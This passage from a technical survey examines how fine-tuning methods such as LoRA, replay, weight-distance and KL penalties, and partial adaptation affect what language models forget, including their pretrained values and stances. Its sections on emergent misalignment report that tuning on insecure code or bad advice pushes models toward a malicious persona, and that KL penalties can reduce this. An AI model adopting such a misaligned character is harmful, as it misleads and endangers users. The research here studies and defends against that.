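*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the most serious challenge to LoRA's reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had compared the two methods at the learning rate that worked best for each. Liu, Wang and Zhang tried many learning rates, saved checkpoints during training and plotted what each checkpoint had learned against what it had forgotten. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The overall result was the same for Llama 2 7B on mathematics. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding.

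This suggests that full tuning at a lower learning rate can provide much of LoRA's apparent protection, provided the developer uses the same optimiser that trained the base model. Two other comparisons between models that had learned the same amount support this. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned 168 new answers on one test forgot 188 old ones with full tuning and 176 with rank-16 LoRA. On a medical test, LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models learned Spanish after English. Those trained at lower learning rates had forgotten less English by the time they reached the same loss on Spanish, though the benefit shrank as the rate fell further.

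Among methods that train only a small correction, plain LoRA remains a good choice. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six of these methods, using three random seeds for each and choosing their learning rates separately. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. The paper also reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. Only nine documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, so many published differences could be noise.

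### Why values can move when skills do not

All these measures of forgetting concern knowledge, reasoning or the ability to predict text. There is a mathematical reason to expect values to behave differently. Liu, Wang and Zhang approximate the effect of a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ on the pretraining loss as

$$L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta$$

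where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula has no term proportional to $\Delta\theta$ itself, because pretraining ends near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero. A stance has no such protection. Pretraining did not maximise the model's support for some policy, so the score $s$ for that support generally does have a slope:

$$s(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx s(\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta s \cdot \Delta\theta$$

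Halving the weight change would cut the rise in pretraining loss to a quarter, but the shift in stance only to a half. A method that keeps the change small can therefore show little damage on tests of general language ability and still shift the model's stances.

Experiments confirm that LoRA can change a model's stances. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training LoRA's small corrections on ordinary tasks such as summarisation changed models' political scores, which the researchers had not expected from so few parameters. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), rank-64 LoRA on left-leaning economics data also moved a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to the left on criminal justice, health and science. Scores on each of these three topics moved by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores on a control category moved by at most 0.024.

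The large losses of planted compassion occurred under LoRA at rank 16, too. Both Seawell and colleagues and Brazilek and Tidmarsh set $\alpha$ to 8 for the later tuning, a quarter of the 32 given by Biderman and colleagues' rule of $\alpha = 2r$. Both groups used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the bottom of the range that usually worked best for LoRA in Biderman and colleagues' tests. These settings should have made the first updates small, but they may not have been the best for retention, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found more forgetting with $\alpha = 8$ than with $\alpha = 2r$ at equal task performance.

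Both teams had also planted the compassion with LoRA. Seawell and colleagues planted it with the same rank and scaling as in the later tuning, but with four times the learning rate. If a low-rank correction was enough to add the value, another one could plausibly remove it. Values that a model learned over the whole of pretraining may depend on much more of the network, so tuning with LoRA could preserve them better, but the planted-compassion experiments can't settle whether it does.

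### When a low rank makes the change broader

Restricting the weights can also have an unwanted effect on what a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full tuning on the same data. LoRA used the lower learning rate, so a higher rate cannot explain the difference.

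They also compared the shift in the model's internal activity with a direction for a misaligned character. The cosine similarity was 0.17 at rank 1, a move towards that character, and −0.10 under full tuning, a slight move away.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to capacity. They argue that a small weight change can make insecure code more probable by making the model act as a malicious character, which the base model already contains. Full tuning has enough capacity to teach the model insecure coding itself, so the character isn't necessary. This fits Jason's LessWrong post, which links concentrated weight changes to emergent misalignment.

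The explanation has a worrying implication for instruction tuning. The easiest way to fit many responses at once may be to adopt the character who would have written them, so LoRA could change the assistant's character more than full tuning would. But the result depends on the data. Full tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt studied only Qwen2.5 models, and some of their results come from a single run.

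### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate LoRA's effect on values, a researcher would plant a value in a base model, prepare a control without it, and tune both on the same instructions, once with LoRA and once in full. The researcher would try several learning rates for each method, because full tuning at a lower rate might preserve the value as well as LoRA does, as it did for skills. The researcher would also save frequent checkpoints, pair LoRA and full-tuning checkpoints that follow instructions equally well, and compare retention within each pair. Otherwise, one method could retain more of the value only because the model had learned less about following instructions.

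Nobody appears to have run this comparison. The nearest is in Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They tuned base models on survey questions, with answers that matched the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers, $p$, that came from the first group, and measured how often the tuned model sided with that group:

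$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and the model gives the Democrats' majority answer 85% of the time, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

Liu, Xu and colleagues found amplification in every model they tested when the questions were covered by the training data. As a robustness check, they also compared LoRA with full tuning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. But amplification measures how strongly a model adopts the views in its tuning data, not how much of an earlier view survives. The data also taught the models to pick survey answers, not to follow instructions in general.

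### Scaling the change down after training

A developer can also reduce the effect of tuning once it is over. Partial adaptation takes the difference between the tuned and base weights and adds only part of it to the base model:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

The interpolated model is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. For a LoRA model, interpolating means multiplying the correction by $\lambda$. This requires no training, so anyone can do it with a model whose base and tuned weights are both public.

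İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (*Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, EMNLP 2025) tested 18 models at nine values of $\lambda$. They measured performance on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and used AlpacaEval to compare the models' answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's. The table shows five of the models. The last column is the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the fully tuned model to the mixture that did best on the 21 tasks.

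| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −7.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

All 18 models did best on the language tasks at some $\lambda$ below 1, and 17 of them beat both the base and the tuned version. Open-ended answers worsened by widely varying amounts. In many larger models, the win rate levelled off well before $\lambda$ reached 1. Llama 3 70B at $\lambda = 0.625$ kept at least 99% of its win rate and improved by 4.9% on the language tasks.

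İrsoy and colleagues measured skills, not values, but that levelling off is encouraging. If the last third of the weight change adds little to a model's usefulness as an assistant, a developer could remove it and perhaps recover some of the base model's dispositions. How much the developer could recover would depend on how stances vary with $\lambda$. In the earlier example, tuning moved the log-odds of support from +2 to −2. If the log-odds change in proportion to $\lambda$, they would be −0.5 at $\lambda = 0.625$, which is a 38% probability of support. That is well above the tuned model's 12%, but the model would still usually oppose a policy that the base model supported.

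Partial adaptation also scales all the changes from tuning by the same factor, including those to format, refusals and opinions. Scaling these separately might work better. *Geometry of Values* describes swapping a model's ethical stance by combining scaled weight differences, one of them for instruction following alone. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this kept at least 80% of the performance of direct tuning. But the researchers had deliberately tuned for the stances, using pairs of opposing values. In ordinary instruction data, opinions are not separated from the other things the model learns from it.

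A first test of partial adaptation on values would take little compute and no training. Asking nine mixtures each of Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions five times would produce 24,750 answers. The rule for early stopping also applies here, with $\lambda$ in place of the training step. Mixtures close to the base model may answer badly, so measuring them would require the same precautions as measuring a base model.

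### Penalties on distance from the original weights

LoRA restricts the directions of change. A penalty can restrict its size during training by adding a cost for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \gamma \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version every $F_i$ is 1, so moving any weight by a given amount adds the same penalty. Ordinary weight decay usually pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their original values. In Biderman and colleagues' tests, adding it to full tuning did not reduce forgetting.

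Larger weight changes can cause more forgetting, but changes of the same size can cause different amounts of it. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analysed a simplified model of attention and found signs of an abrupt transition to forgetting as the LoRA correction grew. In Li, Lu and Liu's experiments, restoring the strongest parts of the original matrices reduced forgetting most, sometimes even when this changed the weights less than restoring weaker parts. After tests that included full tuning with a distance penalty, Drake and Eberstadt concluded that the size of the weight change did not explain why LoRA and full tuning gave such different results.

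The weighted version addresses this by giving a large $F_i$ to weights that earlier abilities depend on. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies such a penalty to LoRA, using sample data to estimate the sensitivities. The penalty reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties preserved more but slowed or reduced learning, and broader sample data gave better protection.

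When the goal is to preserve values, the hard part is choosing the sample data. Sensitivities estimated from general text protect the weights that matter most for predicting that text, and a stance that affects one word in a few hundred will contribute little to the estimate. A developer could instead estimate them from the base model's answers to questions about the values that should survive. The penalty would then limit changes to the weights behind those answers and leave the others freer to change as the model learns the format of a conversation.

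## Mixing pretraining text into the tuning data

A developer can also limit forgetting by mixing earlier training text into the tuning data, which is called replay. Any change that makes the model worse at predicting that text then raises the training loss, so the developer doesn't need to estimate which weights matter. Most of the evidence for replay concerns how well a model still predicts general text, but a model can keep that ability while the assistant adopts new opinions.

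### Setting the share of replay

The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1-a)\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + a\,L_{\text{PT}}(\theta)$$

where $a$ is the share of replay. A developer can draw each training example from the pretraining corpus with probability $a$, or compute the two losses on separate batches and weight them. Some researchers write the sum as $L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{PT}}$, which amounts to $a = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A large weight does not require much text. Several experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used $\lambda = 10$, or $a = 0.91$, although by default each replay batch was only a quarter the size of the tuning batch.

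Replay data's share of the examples can also differ from its share of the loss. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a mixture with 59 replay examples for every 197 new ones, and notes that the effect on the loss depends on how many tokens each example contains, which tokens are counted and how the software averages them.

Suppose a batch holds 100 conversations, each with 250 response tokens that count towards the loss. A replayed document has 2,048 tokens, all of which count. If the developer swaps five conversations for documents, replay makes up 5% of the examples but 10,240 of the 33,990 counted tokens, or 30%. So $a$ is 0.30 if the software averages the loss over all tokens, and 0.05 if it averages within each example first. To keep all 100 conversations and get $a = 0.01$ when averaging over all tokens, the developer needs about 250 replay tokens per batch, or one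 document in every eight batches.

Replay adds little compute at such shares. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, note that if a share $a$ of the steps goes to replay, the same tuning data takes $1/(1-a)$ times as many steps. That is 1% more at $a = 0.01$, 11% more at $a = 0.1$ and twice as many at $a = 0.5$.

### How little text is enough

OpenAI used replay in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The researchers added it during reinforcement learning, not SFT, with an extra term in the objective:

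$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{PT}}}\big[\log P_\theta(x)\big]$$

$D_{\text{PT}}$ is the pretraining corpus and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. Without the term, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on several public language tests. The term reduced the losses on every test, and with a suitable $\gamma$ it reversed them on two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty never fully reversed those two losses. Human raters liked the model's answers about as much with the term as without it. On tests for social stereotypes, the finished model was about as biased as GPT-3, its base model. The versions trained without the term were no less biased than GPT-3 either, so the term doesn't explain this result.

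Developers now often quote 1% as the share of pretraining text to mix into tuning data. The figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), in which Bethune, Grangier and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, code and legal documents. They varied the amount of tuning text and mixed in pretraining text at shares from 0 to 5%. In one run, a 1% share, only about 600,000 tokens, was enough to prevent most forgetting.

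They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L_{\text{PT}} = L_{\text{PT}}^{0} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Ba)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{\text{PT}}^{0}$ is the loss before tuning, $D$ is the number of tuning tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Replay therefore divides the middle term by $(1+Ba)^{\alpha}$. The table gives this divisor, calculated from the fitted constants, for four kinds of tuning text.

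| Tuning text | Divisor at 1% replay | Divisor at 5% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 28 | 93 |
| Code | 5.5 | 14 |
| Emails | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2.0 | 4.3 |

So 1% replay helps far more when the tuning text is unlike the pretraining text, which is also when models forget most without replay. The constant $E$ stays at about 0.05 whatever the share of replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher during tuning than at the end of pretraining.

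None of these runs used conversations, and the models had trained on only 100 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on more than 800. The difference matters because *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that small models trained for very long have little spare capacity and must give up some old knowledge to learn anything new, even with replay. Meta has not released Llama 3's pretraining data, so the researchers replayed Olmo 3's instead when they tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a hardware design language. With the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more general knowledge than it did without replay, perhaps because it had to learn a new corpus as well as a new task. A substitute corpus would also bring its own mix of opinions, which is a further drawback when the aim is to preserve values.

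Replay can help a model learn its new task. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. With the best share of replay, the models predicted held-out tuning text as well as if they had trained on up to 1.87 times as much tuning data. The researchers suggest that replay steadies the first steps of tuning and reduces overfitting. This is useful for instruction following, but a model that predicts held-out responses better may also have learned the opinions in them better.

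### What replay leaves free to change

Replaying a Victorian sermon trains the model to continue sermons, not to answer as an assistant. Replay preserves $P(\text{stance} \mid \text{question}, \text{speaker})$ for the speakers in the replayed documents, while SFT changes it for the assistant. A model with enough capacity can lower both losses at once by continuing the sermon as before and giving GPT-4.1's view of divorce in a chat. *Forgetting in Language Models* attributes the success of replay to this ability to learn new data without changing predictions on old data, but the same ability means that replay may fail to preserve the assistant's values.

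At 1%, few replayed documents will mention any particular value. In the example above, a run of 1,000 batches would include about 120 replayed documents. If one document in a thousand discusses how people should treat animals, the run will probably include none of those. Generic replay could then protect a stance on animals only indirectly, by preserving weights that the stance shares with other text.

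This indirect protection may still be useful. Luo and colleagues found that models stop producing old forms well before their internal representations of those forms decay. Replay continually trains the model to keep such representations, so it might make a lost stance easier to revive even if the assistant no longer expresses it. A historian could also skip the chat format and have the tuned model continue a letter or an editorial, where replay should have preserved more of the corpus's outlook.

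A developer cannot count on harmless text to dilute unwanted opinions in the tuning data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data does not always weaken what a model learns from other data.

### Generic text, value documents and conversations

A developer who wants to protect a value can mix in generic pretraining text, documents that carry the value, or conversations in which the assistant expresses it. The evidence for each is different.

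The results for generic text are mostly losses on general text and scores on knowledge or reading tests. They do not include the assistant's stances before and after tuning. Baines and colleagues mixed their charter and profit documents with an equal amount of generic text, but they did this in midtraining and as standard practice, so their main results don't show what the generic text contributed or whether it would help during instruction tuning.

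Replaying only documents about the value avoids the problem that such documents are rare in pretraining text. Tice and colleagues, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, and Baines and colleagues all used such documents only before the later tuning, so their results show how well a planted value lasts without replay, but not how much replay during tuning would add. There is reason to doubt that it would add much. After tuning that included a small share of conflicting examples, the model of Baines and colleagues could still recite and endorse its charter, but it usually chose profit. More charter documents might have strengthened what the model said about the charter without changing which ship it picked.

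Conversations train the assistant's own answers, and they have been tested on at least one disposition, refusing harmful requests. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had instruction-tuned models write safety-related requests and answer them. They mixed these conversations into tuning data for mathematics, medicine and other tasks, as 10% of the examples. Adding the conversations reduced the average rate of harmful responses after tuning from 6.28% to 0.58% in Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 13.7% in Mistral. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed little.

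Most of Llama 3's improvement came from correcting its unsafe answers, not from preserving what the model already did. When Fang and colleagues mixed in its answers unedited, the harmful rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no replay. The rate fell sharply only after they had the unsafe answers rewritten as safe ones. Llama 3 was thus mostly learning from the added conversations to refuse more reliably than before. In OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with, unedited answers worked nearly as well as edited ones.

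Results also depended on which conversations were mixed in and how many. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's harmful rate to 31.6%. After tuning on school mathematics, increasing the share of the model's own edited conversations from 10% to 30% raised the harmful rate on one difficult test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suspect that too much added data makes it harder for the model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The best share for preserving refusals was well above 1%, but beyond some point adding more weakened them.

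These were refusals learned in post-training. For a value from pretraining, someone has to write or select conversations that express it, and the model may then score high only because it learned from them. If a control model reaches the same score after tuning on the same mixture, the conversations retaught the value rather than preserving it. That may be good enough for a commercial assistant, but it defeats the purpose for a historian, because the answers would reflect whoever wrote the conversations.

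### Moving the tuning data into pretraining

Researchers can also mix some of the tuning data into the pretraining text. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models on web text, trained them on music texts or instructions, and then tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining text also included part of the music or instruction data.

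In the music experiments, models with and without early exposure predicted the music texts about equally well right after the second stage. After the chemistry tuning, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. This held even when every model trained on each music text exactly once, so the benefit did not come only from extra training. Testing a model right after it learns a capability can therefore fail to show how durable that capability is.

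Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers, in which the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, $uv$. Gradient descent changes $u$ in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$, so if both are zero, neither can grow. When pretraining has not formed a separate feature for the new material, later training has to fit that material by changing features that other text also uses. The next round of tuning changes those shared features again and reverses what the earlier training did. A little early exposure to the material lets a separate feature form, and tuning data that never activates that feature does not change it. Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, so the effect should be weaker in them.

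Spreading the special data through pretraining probably also helps because the general text in every batch limits changes that would damage other predictions. A model that has already learned some of the material also needs a smaller change later. Experiments fit this account. In them, 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% from a 300-million-token collection of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After further tuning on the same collection, they predicted both it and general text better than models that had trained on the collection only at the end. In the music experiments, replaying general text as 10% or 20% of the tuning data did not make up for the lack of early exposure. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model without it, which casts doubt on the common assumption that tuning a large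 finished model is the cheapest way to specialise it.

The benefit depends on having enough text. When there were only 3 million tokens of music, long pretraining runs repeated them so often that the models overfitted, and early exposure could do harm. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal welfare documents total 5.12 million tokens, so a developer who wanted to spread such a collection over a full pretraining run would probably need to write more documents first.

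All these results are losses or test scores for skills and knowledge. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) comes closer to measuring values. It reports that using human feedback throughout pretraining reduced toxic text and leaks of personal information much more than adding feedback at the end. But the models with early feedback also trained on more of it, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

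The effect of moving data into pretraining on pretrained values depends largely on which data the developer moves. Early exposure to documents that carry a value should make that value more durable, in line with what Minder and colleagues found for their persona reflections. Early exposure to ordinary assistant data could leave later tuning with less to change, but it would also make the opinions in that data more durable. A developer could reduce this risk by moving only conversations on neutral subjects into pretraining. Even those would add a modern assistant's voice to the corpus, which a researcher studying the outlook of old texts would want to keep out.

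## KL penalties and training on the model's own outputs

Replay requires the pretraining text or a good substitute. A developer who has only the base model can instead add a penalty that grows as the tuned model's predictions move away from the base model's.

### What the penalty measures

The usual measure of the distance between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ each assign a probability to every possible next token $v$, then

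$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In words, this is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, over tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalised SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and both terms are averages over tokens. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the reference counts against the data. Suppose the base model answers yes to some question 90% of the time and the tuning data answers yes 10% of the time. If the model can fit any probability, the loss at that token is lowest at 15% yes when $\beta = 0.1$, and at 57% when $\beta = 1$. A small $\beta$ therefore gives little protection against data that openly contradicts a stance.

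KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the order determines which distribution supplies the samples. Researchers usually call it "forward" KL when the fixed distribution comes first and "reverse" KL when the trained model comes first. The table lists the penalty in nats for three changes at a single token.

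| Change from reference to tuned model | Model first (reverse) | Reference first (forward) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a policy falls from 90% to 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| A minority view falls from 10% to 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| A disclaimer rises from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL is better at preventing new habits, such as saying "I don't have personal opinions", while forward KL is better at preserving views that the base model expresses only sometimes. Forward KL therefore suits a historian who wants to know how divided opinion was in a corpus.

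### Rare choices and the choice of prompts

Developers usually compute the penalty on the tuning data, where they already have the tokens. The average over those tokens can hide a reversed stance. The first row of the table comes from

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

That is a large change for one token. But if one token in 1,000 changes this much and the rest stay the same, average KL rises by only 0.0018 nats per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 0.00018 to the loss, which a slightly better prediction of bullet points would outweigh. The words after the verdict add little to the penalty, because KL compares the two models' predictions after the same preceding text. Once an answer has begun with "no", the base model will also predict arguments for "no".

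A developer can add a second penalty on a separate set $V$ of value questions, worded so that the first token of the answer is the verdict:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{tuning data}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in V}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty for the same reversal is now 1.76 nats per question, about 1,000 times as large as before. Even if the developer averages over answers of 20 tokens, the penalty is 0.088 nats per token, 50 times as large. Nobody has to write example answers for this term. It also preserves proportions. If the base model is split 60 to 40 on a question, the penalty is lowest when the tuned model has the same split.

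The developer still has to list the values in advance. The tuned model could also give the same one-word verdicts as before but different advice in longer answers, much as the ship-dispatch model of Baines and colleagues still endorsed its charter while choosing profit. Any test should therefore use open questions from outside $V$. No published experiment appears to have tried such a penalty on values learned in pretraining.

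### A penalty that preserved good behaviour

The best evidence that a KL penalty can protect a disposition concerns emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a penalty of strength 0.1. They computed the penalty on the harmful data, using the original assistant as the reference. GPT-4o-mini then judged the tuned models' answers to unrelated questions and to new questions on the same subject as the tuning data. The table gives the percentage of answers judged misaligned.

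| Tuning data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, with penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the misalignment on unrelated questions, and between a third and three fifths of it on questions about the subject of the tuning data. So it did more than slow all learning equally, although each figure comes from a single run. It may have worked despite the averaging problem because a malicious character changes the probabilities of many more words than a changed view on one policy does.

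The protection may not last through later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty. A developer who uses the penalty during SFT would therefore probably need it in later stages too.

### When the reference is a base model

The reference model in that experiment already behaved as the tuned model should, but a base model does not. Suppose a base model begins an answer after only 5% of questions, and the tuned model should do so after 99%. Learning to answer then requires a KL divergence of 2.91 nats at the first token, more than the 1.76 nats required to reverse a stance. A penalty strong enough to preserve the stance would also work against turning the model into an assistant.

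Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty could prevent almost all learning on some tasks. They taught the model to simplify algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions, but with the penalty the model scored 0% or 1%. The penalty did not lower the score on questions about Faroese texts, where the model had also started at 0%. It reached 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. A plausible reason is that the reference model strongly predicted answers based on the usual meaning of a plus sign, but had no similarly strong predictions about Faroese.

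The remedy is to give the base model a prompt $c$ that makes it answer questions, and to use the prompted model as the reference:

$$P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) = P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

The tuned model sees only $x$. If the prompt raises the base model's probability of answering from 5% to 95%, learning to answer adds about 0.02 nats of KL divergence instead of 2.91. If the prompt leaves the base model's stance alone, reversing that stance still adds 1.76 nats. The penalty is therefore small for the change the developer wants and much larger for reversing the stance.

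A developer can go further by dropping the outside responses and training the model only to match its own prompted predictions. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, called context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It avoids importing GPT-4.1's opinions through the responses. But the prompt also selects one of the many speakers the base model can imitate, and training then makes that selection permanent. Averaging the reference predictions over several prompts with examples on neutral subjects would reduce this risk.

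### References that move

Several recent methods deal with the conflict differently, by letting the reference change during training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare the model with a recent copy of itself. For each training token, they take the ratio of the new probability to the copy's:

$$r_t = \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

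A token stops contributing to the update when $r_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.28$ in the main experiments. The current model replaces the copy every few steps. The limit mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a style of reasoning that the model was still learning.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, then tested it on other subjects and on following instructions. Its average score was 59.9 before training, 57.9 after ordinary SFT, 57.4 after SFT with a KL penalty of strength 0.5, and 61.3 after training with their method. However, they chose each checkpoint by its mathematics score, so the penalised model trained for 900 steps and the ordinary SFT model for 700. The longer training may have offset the penalty's effect. When they never updated the reference copy, the model followed instructions as well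 as before but learned little mathematics.

A moving reference is a weakness when the goal is to preserve values, because it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move in total. If each update of the reference allows a probability to grow by a factor of 1.28, a stance can rise from 10% to 90% in about nine updates, since $1.28^9 \approx 9.2$. At one update every eight steps, that takes 72 steps, and the run lasted 1,300.

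Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, first train an ordinary SFT model, then return to the original model and train it towards the SFT model in stages. At each stage, they blend the current model's predictions with the SFT model's and train towards the blend. On a synthetic mathematics task, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 93.6%, about the same as after SFT at a low learning rate (93.0%). Its general ability score fell less, from 57.1% before training to 53.3%, compared with 49.6% after the low-learning-rate SFT.

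But they prove that, if each stage fits its target exactly, the model converges to the SFT model, including its opinions. With their default settings of five stages and an equal blend, a stance that starts at 90% and is at 10% in the SFT model would end at about 11%. The staged method may preserve abilities that the tuning data doesn't mention, but it doesn't protect a stance that the data opposes.

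Other developers keep the reference model fixed. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with a rule that weights each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, and reports stable results on mathematics and medicine over a range of penalty strengths. According to *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the developers used this method with a penalty strength of 0.1 to tune a 744-billion-parameter model, and estimated KL from the tokens in the training data. Their formula gives a true KL estimate only for tokens generated by the model being trained, so they applied a looser penalty on changed probabilities. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) attributes a gain of 2.71 points over plain SFT in a 32-billion-parameter model to a KL penalty.

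The results reported for these methods measure skills, knowledge and chat quality. Zhu and colleagues describe one set of experiments, which starts from a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as human alignment, but its benchmarks measure the quality of answers rather than the stances they express. The misalignment scores of Kaczér and colleagues still come closest to measuring values, but they concern an assistant's safety training.

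### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL term. Among versions that had learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier scores on six general benchmarks, while those trained with SFT lost much more.

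To find out why, the researchers built a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so many different patterns of answers are perfectly correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. A curve based on forward KL from the original network, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting under both kinds of training. The size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

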